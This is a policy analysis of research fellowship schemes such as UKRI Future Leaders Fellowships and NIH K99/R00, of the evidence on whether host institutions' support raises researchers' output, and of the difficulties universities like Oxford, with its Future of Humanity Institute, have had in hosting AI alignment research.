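UKRI normally pays universities 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, an estimate that includes a share of building and administration costs. The university pays the rest. UKRI's share of the fellow's salary falls further in years three, five and seven, and the university may not use the award to cover the difference. The table's last column assumes that the fellow costs £60,000 a year to employ and gets no pay rises.

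| Year | UKRI's share of salary | University's share | University pays each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 20% | £12,000 |
| 3–4 | 60% | 40% | £24,000 |
| 5–6 | 40% | 60% | £36,000 |
| 7 | 20% | 80% | £48,000 |

Over seven years the university pays £192,000 of the £420,000, or about 46 per cent. By the end it is paying £48,000 a year, so keeping the fellow costs £12,000 a year more. If UKRI paid the whole salary for seven years and then stopped, the university would have to find £60,000 a year, and a dean looking for savings would have a stronger reason to let the contract end.

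This works less well if UKRI does not renew the fellowship after four years, because the university's cost then rises from £24,000 to £60,000 when it may already have doubts about the fellow. Renewal money is also limited, typically to £567,000 of full economic cost over the three years, because UKRI expects the host to be paying more by then.

Fellows keep their research time as UKRI pays a smaller share of their salary. UKRI expects most fellows to spend all their working time on the fellowship, which includes training and career development. A university fellow may spend up to six hours a week on other work, provided it helps their career, and can refuse requests to spend those hours on extra teaching. That leaves at least 84 per cent of a 37-hour week for the fellowship, more than NIH requires of most R00 holders or the ERC requires of its grant holders.

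UKRI tells reviewers to ignore matched funding beyond the standard 20 per cent, so universities cannot improve a candidate's chances just by offering more cash. It does assess a statement of up to 1,000 words on the host's support, written from the perspective of a senior figure such as a pro-vice-chancellor. The statement must explain how the host will protect the fellow's time and what practical or financial help it will give. Unlike the ERC's fixed letter, it can contain specific promises, such as access to a particular instrument. It can also be vague, though it may then score badly.

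### A cap on applications

UKRI's guidance for hosts, *Future Leaders Fellowships Round 11* (2026), caps the number of applications from each university according to how many researchers it entered in the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. The five largest institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, may submit ten applications each, while the 95 smallest may submit two. Every university can add one or two clinicians, and eligible research institutes have no cap.

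If every institution on the list used its full allowance, UKRI would receive about 500 applications, plus up to 170 from the extra clinicians. It received more than 800 in the sixth round, which took so long to assess that UKRI extended the round by a year.

UKRI imposed the caps to reduce the load on reviewers, but universities have their own reason to be selective, because they have promised to employ the winners. Motsi-Omoijiade, Francombe and colleagues found that some universities were already sifting candidates before the caps, partly for this reason. Their report for UKRI, *Evaluation of the Future Leaders Fellowship scheme* (2024), is the main source of evidence on how the scheme works in practice.

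One fellow said that their university had favoured people without a permanent post. At another university, only people who already had one could apply. Under the second policy, the host promises almost nothing new, since it would be employing the fellow anyway. The policy also excludes the people who most need the promise. UKRI allows people with permanent posts to apply, but they have to show that they are not yet independent and that the fellowship would differ clearly from their present job.

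### Businesses and charities

The permanent-post condition applies to academic hosts, which in this scheme include universities, research institutes and hospital trusts. Businesses and charities apply separately through Innovate UK, UKRI's agency for business innovation, in a competition that closed in November 2026. They must still support the fellow's salary and make explicit commitments, such as protected time, access to facilities and mentoring by senior staff.

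The main difference is how much of the cost the funder covers. Under Innovate UK's *Future Leaders Fellowships* competition, a small company can get up to 70 per cent of its eligible costs for industrial research, and a large company up to 50 per cent. For work closer to market, the limits fall to 45 and 25 per cent. A large company would therefore have to pay at least £500,000 of a £1 million industrial research project. A charity or other nonprofit can get up to 100 per cent if the project is not a commercial activity, but UKRI pays overheads at only 20 per cent of labour costs.

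Research time is much less protected here. A fellow in a company or charity can spend up to half their time on work that the fellowship does not fund, including the host's ordinary business, if this benefits or is necessary for their career development. That may suit a start-up where the fellow is one of five staff and has to deal with customers. It would also let a host use a fellowship to subsidise an employee it already needed, although Innovate UK will not fund business as usual.

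Funders probably have good reason not to demand a permanent post from a company. Open-ended contracts are common in business, so requiring one would add little, and a start-up could offer one in good faith and still run out of money a year later.

### Germany, Spain and the EU

Other European schemes also link a fellowship to a lasting job. Under Germany's Heisenberg professorship, the German Research Foundation pays for a professorship for up to five years, and the university agrees beforehand to take over the post if the professor passes a review. The university then takes on the full cost at once, rather than gradually as under UKRI's taper. But its commitment to fund a particular post is firmer than a promise of a route to one.

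Spain's Ramón y Cajal programme helps pay for five-year contracts that are meant to lead to a permanent post. However, Spanish public universities normally fill such posts by open competition, so a host can create a post suited to the researcher but cannot guarantee that they will get it.

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's main programme for training researchers and helping them move between countries, have generally not required a permanent post. The European Commission's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* (2025) gives some idea of what happens without such a requirement. Two years after their fellowships, 33 per cent of those working in academia had a permanent contract, including 43 per cent of those who had been experienced researchers during the fellowship and 13 per cent of former doctoral candidates. Among those working in companies, about 80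 per cent had permanent contracts.

These figures are a rough baseline at best. More than 5,000 people had completed the follow-up questionnaire, but those with good news may have been more willing to reply. Two years after a postdoctoral fellowship is also early in a career, so a British fellow finishing seven years of funding should do better even if the host's promise had no effect. The Commission acknowledged the problem of insecure jobs in 2025, when it announced Choose Europe for Science, a pilot scheme to promote more sustainable research careers.

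To show that a permanent-post condition works, a funder would have to follow its former fellows and compare them with similar researchers who were not promised a permanent post. UKRI planned to do this.

### What fellows said about their hosts

In 2022 UKRI commissioned RAND Europe, a nonprofit research organisation, to evaluate the first six rounds of the scheme. Motsi-Omoijiade and colleagues interviewed 24 fellows, four from each round, chosen to cover a mix of subjects, sectors, genders and grant sizes. They also spoke to nine people at host institutions, six unsuccessful applicants and the people running the scheme, and reviewed UKRI's documents and grant data.

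They concluded that the scheme was working well. Fellows liked its length and flexibility, and several hosts had been generous. One, for example, reduced a fellow's teaching, and another paid for doctoral students to work with the fellow. But around a quarter of the fellows interviewed had not felt well supported. According to the report's notes, these complaints came from six people, five of them at universities. Two described heavy teaching, two described too much administration, and one described a lack of protected research time. The sixth met resistance within university departments, where people had a poor understanding of the support the fellow needed.

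The interviews show that some departments overloaded fellows despite a signed commitment, but six people are too few to say how common bad hosting is. The researchers deliberately picked a varied group, which is better for finding out what goes wrong than how often. Even if they had picked the 24 at random from the 499 fellows funded in those rounds, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 12 to 45 per cent.

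One fellow said that departments in the same university ran the fellowship differently and gave fellows different amounts of freedom. This would be expected if a pro-vice-chancellor makes the promise but a head of department assigns the teaching. The head may never have read the statement and still needs people to teach the department's courses.

Two fellows said that universities often promote people partly for their teaching and administrative work, so a fellow who refuses all of it may have a weaker case for promotion. The six hours a week should help, if the fellow can choose how to use them. But a fellow who must run a large course to qualify for the permanent post might have trouble fitting it into six hours.

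UKRI told the evaluators that it had limited influence over hosts and relied on fellows to learn whether hosts were keeping their commitments, though it was trying to collect more data. But fellows have reasons to keep quiet, because they would be complaining about the people who may decide whether they get a permanent job. One fellow assumed that moving to another host would take a lot of paperwork and a strong case that the current host had failed them. The ERC does not impose these requirements on grant holders who want to move.

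The evaluation came out in March 2024, too early to test the main promise. The government had announced the scheme in 2018, so no fellow could have completed seven years of funding. RAND Europe was due to report on the scheme's impact later that year, using surveys of hosts and of fellows' careers. UKRI said the study would be quasi-experimental, comparing fellows with similar people who did not get the award. The impact report does not seem to have been published, so it is still unknown what share of fellows end up in open-ended posts and how many of them would have got one anyway.

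### When the host runs short of money

A university can intend to keep a promise and still be unable to. A British employer can make the holder of an open-ended post redundant. Times Higher Education's *New British Academy fellows at risk in Exeter jobs cull* reports that scholars at the University of Exeter learned their jobs were at risk around the time the British Academy elected them as fellows. This fellowship is an honour for established scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the university makes no commitment as part of it. One of the new fellows, Gleave, said about a quarter of his department were likely to lose their jobs. If senior academics with national honours face this risk, a new group leader does too.

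A university that gave a UKRI fellow an open-ended post and made them redundant two years later would apparently have met the condition. UKRI could hardly demand more, because no university can guarantee a job regardless of its finances. But this means a permanent post protects a fellow much better against the grant ending than against the university getting into financial trouble.

Funders can also cause these problems. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (December 2026) reported that the leaders of three internationally known neuroscience programmes were leaving the University of Cambridge after the Medical Research Council, which is part of UKRI, withdrew core support. The case concerns established programmes rather than new fellows, but it shows that one part of a funder can ask universities for long commitments while another withdraws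 money that had helped to keep scientists there.

In the United States, a university that is short of money may not make a promise at all. Harvard paused faculty and staff hiring in March 2025, citing financial uncertainty caused by federal policy, and other universities restricted hiring that year. A K99 holder who looks for a faculty job in such a year can miss out on both the job and the R00, even though no university has broken a promise.

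NIH bars universities from making a job contingent on the R00, but a university that withdraws an offer because its whole budget has collapsed has not done that. The ban therefore gives researchers limited help in this situation, and they would have to start looking again with less time left.

Under the British scheme, a university makes its commitment when the fellow applies, so a hiring freeze a year later should matter less, and the fellow has a salary for at least four years. The risk comes later, when the university has to find the money for a post it promised several years earlier, possibly under a different vice-chancellor.

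### Which promises a funder can check

Sharing the salary is the easiest promise to enforce. UKRI pays a smaller share at each step of the taper and the university owes its employee the rest, so nobody has to check compliance. The university could still recover some of the cost by giving the fellow less support elsewhere, such as equipment or a doctoral student.

A funder can also check whether a fellow got a permanent post by asking the fellow or looking at the contract. UKRI already keeps a public database of fellows with contact details, so it could count how many of each university's former fellows hold open-ended posts. It would need to ask why people left, to distinguish those who took better jobs elsewhere from those whose contracts ended. It should count permanent appointments rather than offers of a route to one, because a university can offer every fellow a route and appoint none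 of them.

A fellow who started in 2027 might not learn until 2034 that the university had no intention of keeping them, and barring the university from future awards would not give them a job. The penalty would mostly hurt younger researchers at the same university, and perhaps colleagues in departments that had treated their own fellows well, so a funder might hesitate to impose it. It would also do little to deter a host that never expected to apply again.

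Promises of equipment and space can be checked if they are specific. UKRI reserves the right to confirm at any time that a fellow is getting the resources the host described, and it could easily check for two rooms and a technician. "Full access" to university facilities, which UKRI also expects, is harder to assess, because a fellow may be allowed to use a microscope but find it booked for the next four months.

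Research time is even harder to check. UKRI's six-hour limit is specific, and a funder could ask for the department's teaching timetable, but a timetable does not show marking, preparation or committee work the fellow felt unable to refuse. UKRI depends on fellows to report this work while their department still has power over their careers. Anonymous surveys of all current fellows would probably help, though a university with only one fellow would know who had complained.

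The renewal after four years is a better time to check than the end of the award, because the host takes part in it and UKRI still controls money that the host and the fellow both want. Before agreeing to pay for years five to seven, UKRI could ask to see a contract for the permanent post, with any conditions written down. If it wasn't satisfied, it would have to decide whether to refuse the money and hurt the fellow, as NIH does when a host offers too small a start-up package. But the fellow would know where they stood, and might still have three years to look for another job.

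## Does host support change what new research leads achieve?

Holding hosts to their promises is worthwhile only if their support affects the research. People who win fellowships often do well afterwards, but this may be because a good host raises what a new group leader can achieve, or because the universities with the best laboratories and largest support packages attract people who would have succeeded almost anywhere. Funders who believe the first explanation should press hosts for more, while those who believe the second could pick good people and let them work where they like.

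### Why success rates do not settle the question

In *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024) followed researchers who applied to NCI for a K99 between 2007 and 2017. By the end of 2022, 65.6 per cent of those who got the K99 had won an R01 or an equivalent grant, compared with 32.4 per cent of applicants whose proposals the review panel discussed but NCI never funded, and 18.6 per cent of applicants whose proposals the panel never discussed.

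Neither group of rejected applicants got money or a host commitment from the scheme, yet one did much better than the other. The panel had evidently detected existing differences between the applicants or their workplaces, and similar differences presumably explain part of the awardees' lead. The award may explain the rest. But people who reached the R00 got a grant and a host's commitment together, so the figures cannot show what the commitment added.

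Strong candidates also tend to end up with strong hosts. In a survey by Schmidt's team, 95 per cent of the 193 past K99 holders who responded said the award had helped them compete for an independent post. If the strongest of them chose the most generous universities, those universities would look like good hosts even if their support had no effect.

A funder could test the effect of host support by giving every winner the same grant and randomly choosing which winners' hosts must also provide a larger start-up package. Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The closest studies compare similar people who started work in different places, or follow people who moved.

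### Similar people, different departments

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, studied 2,453 tenure-track faculty at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. They ranked departments by how well their graduates did at getting faculty jobs elsewhere. They then paired researchers who had gone to work at departments of different rank but had trained at similarly ranked places, had published about as much before getting a faculty job, and were alike in age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training.

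Over the next five years, the researcher at the higher-ranked department in these 194 pairs published 5.1 more papers on average and received 344 more citations. Way and colleagues also compared 359 pairs who worked at similarly ranked departments but had trained at differently ranked ones. The researcher with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish reliably more. Where people worked therefore seems to have mattered more for their output than where they had trained.

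The researcher in the better-placed job published more in only 57.4 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance, so a minority of pairs with large gaps must account for much of the average advantage. The median gap in citations was 112, a third of the mean.

Way and colleagues then tested three other explanations on 555 researchers who did not yet have tenure: that higher-ranked departments hired people who were already more productive, dismissed weaker researchers, or set higher expectations. A department ten places higher had hired people with only 0.28 more papers over the previous five years, and departments of every rank lost people at similar rates. If higher expectations were the cause, new arrivals should have drifted towards their colleagues' typical output, but fewer than 40 per cent did. This left working conditions as the most likely explanation, though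 only by elimination.

Hiring committees may still have seen evidence that the matching did not account for, such as an unusually strong letter of recommendation. Way and colleagues answer that any quality reflected in such evidence should already have shown up in the person's publications. This is only partly convincing, because a postdoc's output depends heavily on the supervisor's projects. A supervisor's letter might describe an ability to choose good problems years before that ability is visible in the postdoc's papers.

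The study also says nothing directly about promises. It measured prestige, which stands in for whatever well-regarded departments provide.

### People to do the work

Two members of the same team later investigated which factor mattered. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) used records of 78,802 faculty at 262 American universities between 2008 and 2017, and separated the papers each professor wrote with junior members of their own group from the rest.

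Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their groups, and 1.05 in the other 13. The difference came almost entirely from papers with group members, as professors wrote about the same number of other papers in both sets of disciplines (0.74 and 0.78 a year). Group members at prestigious universities barely published more than those elsewhere, but professors there had larger groups. Professors who had worked with the same number of juniors over their careers had written about the same number of papers, whether they worked in the top or bottom half of the prestige ranking.

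Zhang and colleagues also followed 778 professors who changed university in mid-career. Some moved to departments with more funded students and postdocs per professor than their old one, and others to departments with fewer. Three to four years later, those who had moved to departments with more had 0.9 more group members on average than similar professors who had moved to departments with fewer. The margin of error was fairly wide, and the test measured group size rather than output.

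The results also call for caution because the team identified group members from co-authored papers, which left out juniors who never published and made unproductive groups look small. The team also had no data on when professors won grants. Many American students and postdocs are paid from their professor's grants, so a department whose professors win many grants could look like a generous host without spending much of its own money.

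It is unclear whether larger groups do better work. Way and colleagues found that computer science departments with more doctoral students per professor published more, but that the additional papers were not necessarily more highly cited.

### What happens when professors move

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) found little sign that professors publish more after moving to a richer department, as they should if a department's resources raise output. The study tracked 11,535 American professors who changed university between 2011 and 2020 and more than 200,000 who stayed.

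Yan and Ni used each mover's record before the move to predict what they would publish afterwards. Actual output stayed within about 5 per cent of the prediction on average, even for people who went to more prestigious universities. They also matched 6,837 movers to three similar non-movers each, and the difference in publications was under 1 per cent. Movers did work with more new co-authors. Yan and Ni concluded that prestigious universities mostly attract people who are already productive.

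This is the best evidence against a strong host effect, and it covers many more people than Way's pairs. But those people had already started their independent careers, so they could bring an agenda, collaborators and often a reputation with them. A new group leader has to build these at the first host. Yan and Ni warn that the result may not apply before a first faculty appointment, and say that institutions shape early networks and training.

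The result also depends on how Yan and Ni predicted output. Assistant professors' output was rising steeply before they moved, and Yan and Ni projected that rise forward in a straight line. Keeping up with that line could take substantial support. In a comparison with other faculty that did not remove individual trends, movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year than just before the move, which Yan and Ni attribute to momentum.

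The two mover studies may be compatible. An extra 0.9 of a group member might add too few papers to detect, and Yan and Ni sorted universities by prestige rather than by how many juniors each professor had. Nearly everyone in both studies had a host that provided a salary, an office and some access to students, so we can learn little from them about the difference between having a host and having none.

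Citations and paper counts show different results. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) compared U.S. faculty who had trained abroad with those who had trained at home. The foreign-trained faculty published 1.13 more papers a year than the U.S.-trained, and 0.89 more than U.S.-trained colleagues of the same rank in the same institution, field and year. They also had more papers among the most cited 1 per cent, but this lead almost disappeared when they were compared with those colleagues. One possible explanation is that the number of papers someone writes depends on the person, while their impact depends on where they work. Another is that universities with highly cited researchers hire more highly cited researchers.

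Working at a well-known institution probably attracts citations too. Across six scientific fields, *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* found that researchers at elite institutions published 8.5 per cent more papers than others in their first 15 years but received 62 per cent more citations. Some of that gap may reflect better work, but some is likely due to visibility.

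### Start-up money

Start-up packages should be the easiest kind of support to study because universities state them in dollars, but the best-known figures come from a short letter in a medical journal. *Sex Differences in Institutional Support for Junior Biomedical Researchers* (Sege, Nykiel-Bub and Selk, 2015) examined applications from 219 junior faculty to two New England grant programmes. The median package was $889,000 for men and $350,000 for women, although they had similar degrees and experience. More of the women did clinical research, where packages were smaller, but the gap was still large among basic scientists, at $980,000 for men and $585,000 for women.

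At the five institutions with more than ten applicants each, median support was $850,000 for men and $483,000 for women. New professors at the same university can therefore get very different support, which is a problem for any study that treats a department as one environment.

Sege and colleagues could not test whether a larger package led to more research, because their publication data were incomplete. A study that followed the same applicants for ten years would be valuable, although the size of a package also reflects how much the university wanted the person.

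Evidence on R00 hosts is suggestive at best. Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, tracked how long R00 holders took to win their next major NIH grant. Those who stayed at their K99 institution were about 29 per cent less likely to win one at any given time than those who moved. People whose R00 host was among the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding also had an advantage. Woitowich and colleagues suggest that people who stay may get smaller start-up packages, though they had no data on this, and that reviewers may doubt their independence. Another possibility is that the strongest candidates get offers from elsewhere and take them.

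### Time and security

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administration. The median professor would pay $68 to avoid an hour of administrative duties, but only 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding. If those values held for larger amounts, relieving a professor of four hours of administration a week for 40 weeks would be worth about as much to them as $109,000 in research money. The choices were hypothetical, and they don't show what professors would produce with the extra time or money.

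There is little direct evidence on whether protected time helps. In *NIH-funded neonatologist physician-scientists*, a survey of doctors who care for newborns and also do research, 70 per cent of respondents felt they had protected time in their first faculty post. But all of them had won NIH funding, and without knowing how many unsuccessful colleagues also had protected time, we can't tell whether it helped. Fellows' complaints to RAND about teaching loads are a reason to think it does, but they don't measure the effect.

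In *A survey of new PIs in the UK* (Acton, Bell and colleagues, 2019), people who had become group leaders or lecturers between 2012 and 2018 reported difficulty recruiting PhD students, securing permanent positions and maintaining a reasonable work-life balance. Trouble recruiting PhD students could be a serious handicap, at least in biology. Across the 398 UK life-science groups covered by *Research groups*, the average group of 7.3 people included three PhD students, more than any other kind of member. A survey of concerns cannot show how much better the respondents would have done without these problems.

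The most relevant evidence on the length of guaranteed funding comes from another hypothetical experiment. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors how an imaginary grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. This suggests that a long fellowship and a permanent post work better together, and that a seven-year grant alone may not persuade a researcher without job security to try something bold. But tenured professors also tend to have established reputations, which may explain their greater willingness to take risks.

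Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent moved the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time, and on average would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

### The case for funding people directly

*The European research elite* (2025), which used survey data on academics in 11 countries, found that institutional factors were weak predictors of who became a top performer. It links this to the "sacred spark", an old idea in sociology that some people have a drive to do research that persists whatever their surroundings.

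The estimates by Bertolotti and colleagues also suggest that research output depends heavily on who gets the money. Within a broad field, they estimate that a researcher at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. They calculate that moving existing money and time to the people who would use them best could raise total output by about 160 per cent, which they treat as an upper bound. However, the estimates cannot separate a researcher's ability from accumulated advantage, such as years at a well-equipped university. If the differences in productivity come mostly from accumulated advantage, the figures are as much a case for generous hosts as for direct awards.

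HHMI's Investigator programme is the usual example of funding people. Myers and Tham summarise an earlier comparison by Azoulay and colleagues, in which HHMI's scientists produced more high-impact and more low-impact papers than leading scientists with NIH grants, and changed research direction more often. HHMI's funding is larger, lasts longer and has fewer constraints, and any of these differences could explain the results. HHMI Investigators keep their university posts and laboratories, so the comparison does not test whether a scientist can do without a host.

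Requiring a host commitment also lets universities block people whom scientific reviewers have already approved. Woitowich and colleagues count more than 300 people who won a K99 in 2019 or earlier and never started an R00. Some probably chose to leave, since Schmidt and colleagues mention moves to industry and universities abroad, but others could not find a suitable post.

The universities using this veto hire mostly from a small group of institutions. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* found that a fifth of American universities had trained 80 per cent of the faculty with American doctorates. This may partly reflect good training. But a talented researcher from an obscure department could easily do better with a panel that reads the proposal than with a hiring committee that also looks at the CV.

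Rich institutions can also promise more. Sege and colleagues report a median package of $830,000 at the quarter of institutions with the most NIH funding and $376,000 at the quarter with the least. NIH's rule against substitution does not close this gap because it compares offers only within an institution.

Awards are less concentrated at the R00 stage, when a host has to make a commitment. According to Woitowich and colleagues, the best-funded institutions (24 of the top 25, since one had no awards) had 45 per cent of K99 holders but only 32 per cent of R00 holders. About 250 institutions had had a K99 holder, and about 350 had hosted an R00. The awards probably spread out because the richest institutions employ far more postdocs than they can hire as professors. Even so, 32 per cent is a large share for so few institutions, and only two R00 holders had started at a historically Black college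 or university.

One scheme cannot show the general effect of host conditions. To measure that, a funder would need to compare the scheme with a similar award that let people work anywhere, including places that could promise very little.

### Which support has the best evidence

The ranking below is a judgement about how good the evidence is, not how useful the support is.

| Kind of support | Best evidence | Main weakness |
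|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff | Larger groups account for most of the extra papers at elite departments (Zhang and colleagues) | Counts papers, and professors' own grants pay for many juniors |
| 2. Control over the research | HHMI's scientists produced more high-impact papers (Azoulay's comparison) | HHMI's funding is also larger and longer |
| 3. Post and salary | Long grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured professors (Myers and Tham) | Hypothetical grants |
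| 4. Administration | Professors would pay to avoid it (Bertolotti and colleagues) | Shows preferences, not results |
| 5. Start-up money | Packages vary widely (Sege and colleagues) | No research outcomes |
| 6. Space and equipment | Little beyond general comparisons of departments | Hard to separate from prestige |
| 7. Standing to apply for grants | None | Nobody seems to have studied it |

The HHMI comparison uses real publications, but it concerns established scientists rather than new research leads. The evidence on administration is also mixed. Way and colleagues found that departments with more administrative and support staff tended to publish less per professor, but that may only mean that large teaching departments need more staff.

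A funder can reasonably insist on the seventh kind of support, the right to apply for grants, without waiting for evidence, because a researcher who cannot apply for a grant will not win it. Start-up money is a harder case, because nobody has shown whether a package of $900,000 achieves much more than one of $500,000.

### From laboratories to computing

The matched-pair study is about computer scientists, so its main result doesn't have to be extrapolated from another field. However, they had all started their faculty jobs by 2011, and those who worked on AI could do so with far less compute than many experiments need today.

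The finding about staff probably applies less strongly to computer science. Zhang and colleagues divided universities into ten prestige bands with roughly equal numbers of faculty. The top band had 31.6 per cent of all funded students and postdocs in biology, about three times its share of faculty, but only 13.2 per cent in computer science. Elite departments therefore have a smaller advantage in staff in computer science than in biology, and something else may explain much of the gap in output that Way and colleagues found.

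Collaborators outside the group may be one reason some leads produce more. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) attributed the output of researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon to having more co-authors per paper. The host doesn't have to employ these co-authors, so an alignment lead could find some of them through programmes that supply junior researchers.

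Laboratory space and start-up money probably matter less for theoretical research. *The Possible Role of Resource Requirements and Academic Career-Choice Risk* contrasts molecular biology, where researchers need space and expensive equipment, with industrial engineering, where much of the work is theoretical or computational and institutional support may matter less. An alignment theorist's needs are closer to the engineer's, while those of someone who runs experiments on large models may be closer to the biologist's. None of these studies recorded how much compute researchers could use. Start-up money in biology is the closest comparison, but its effect on research hasn't been measured either.

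## Can universities host alignment research leads?

The best-documented attempt to host alignment research inside a university ended on 16 April 2024, when the University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study the biggest questions about humanity's future. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and AI became one of its main subjects. Most of the record comes from people who worked there, so it tends to favour FHI.

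### Growth, freeze and closure

FHI began with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. According to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), it had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed this by bringing in much larger donations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic.

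A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and froze it in 2020, along with fundraising at FHI. A year later FHI's largest team left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history based on interviews with former staff. FHI's closing statement says that the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

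Long before FHI closed, its administrators counted the emails it took to get one small grant into an account they could use, after both the funder and the university had approved it, and the total was 308. In 2020, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

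### The university's account

Oxford has said little in public about closing FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university had decided to close it after one of its regular reviews of how best to structure its research, and that it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement explains the decision. Bostrom told Ough that the university told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage it, and Oxford has not contradicted this.

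Ough's history also includes criticism of FHI by former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. The offences were small, such as travelling without risk assessments and leaving the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for junior researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university.

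Sandberg concedes much of this. He says FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and partly failed to reorganise itself as it grew.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he apologised. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email could not have caused it, though it probably hurt FHI.

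When FHI closed, the same faculty still housed the Global Priorities Institute, so it was not hostile to every institute of this kind. The Global Priorities Institute also worked on big-picture questions but, in Ough's judgement, in a form that academics found easier to recognise. FHI had come to employ more people than the faculty, and many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The simplest explanation is probably that a small faculty had an institute too big for it to administer, run by people who saw the faculty's rules as obstacles.

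### Which support failed

Administration was the first thing to fail at FHI. The institute had its own administrators, some of whom worked extraordinary hours, but the faculty still had to process each appointment and release each grant, so the faculty office's workload grew with FHI's funding.

Next, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money, including by applying for grants. FHI's researchers kept some control over their research, since they had no teaching duties and could choose their topics freely. But a research lead who cannot spend a grant has no useful control over the research. Hiring also depended on whom the faculty considered a suitable colleague. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which is a serious handicap in a field that needs computer scientists.

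FHI chose to hire people on contracts of two or three years because, Sandberg writes, firing anyone was basically impossible within the university. He estimates that perhaps 30 per cent of recruits were offered an extension. Short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but they also meant that the faculty could empty the institute by letting them run out.

Start-up money and space mattered less. Donors supplied the money. Desks were short at FHI's peak, but it moved to new offices in 2021.

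A generous funder could not fix these problems from outside. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received. Senior staff also explored moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics or out of Oxford, but none of the plans worked, partly because staff valued the Oxford connection. An ERC-style right to transfer the grant would have given them more bargaining power, but FHI would still have needed a new host willing to take a large and contentious institute.

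GovAI, which left Oxford, describes 2025 as its most productive research year yet in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This is a self-assessment, and the team might have done well at Oxford too, but leaving clearly did not ruin GovAI.

### Getting round slow administration

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, does for university groups some of what FHI's faculty could not do quickly. Researchers stay employed by their universities, and BERI buys equipment, pays for software and travel, and hires people to support the research. Its call for new collaborators offers these services free to the groups BERI selects and describes them as hard or impossible to get through normal university channels. A 2022 forum post by sawyer, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, gives examples that include paying contractors abroad and hiring a research assistant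 for a month on two days' notice.

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations and got 28 replies. On average, respondents estimated that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54 per cent would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only one of the 23 people who answered the relevant question thought BERI had slowed any project down.

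The results should be discounted somewhat because BERI ran the survey itself and mostly sent it to people it had helped recently, half of whom did not reply. The averages also give each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had. Even if the true share of projects that depended on BERI were half the reported figure, it would still be a lot for a service that mostly handles purchases and short-term hiring.

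Much of BERI's help costs little. Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 intake of the programme. One respondent, however, described losing BERI's support after leaving an organisation and having to move operations elsewhere. BERI also cannot give a lead a permanent post, or make a university accept a grant that it does not want to administer. (Some charities go further and take legal responsibility for a researcher's whole project, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship.)

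### Who owns the post

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley combines a university post with support from a charity that can act faster. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a Berkeley professor, so his post belongs to the university and does not end with any grant. Some of the people around him have had different terms. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years for the charity, BERI, to support CHAI, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The grant included one year of support for machine learning researchers whom BERI, rather than the university, would hire.

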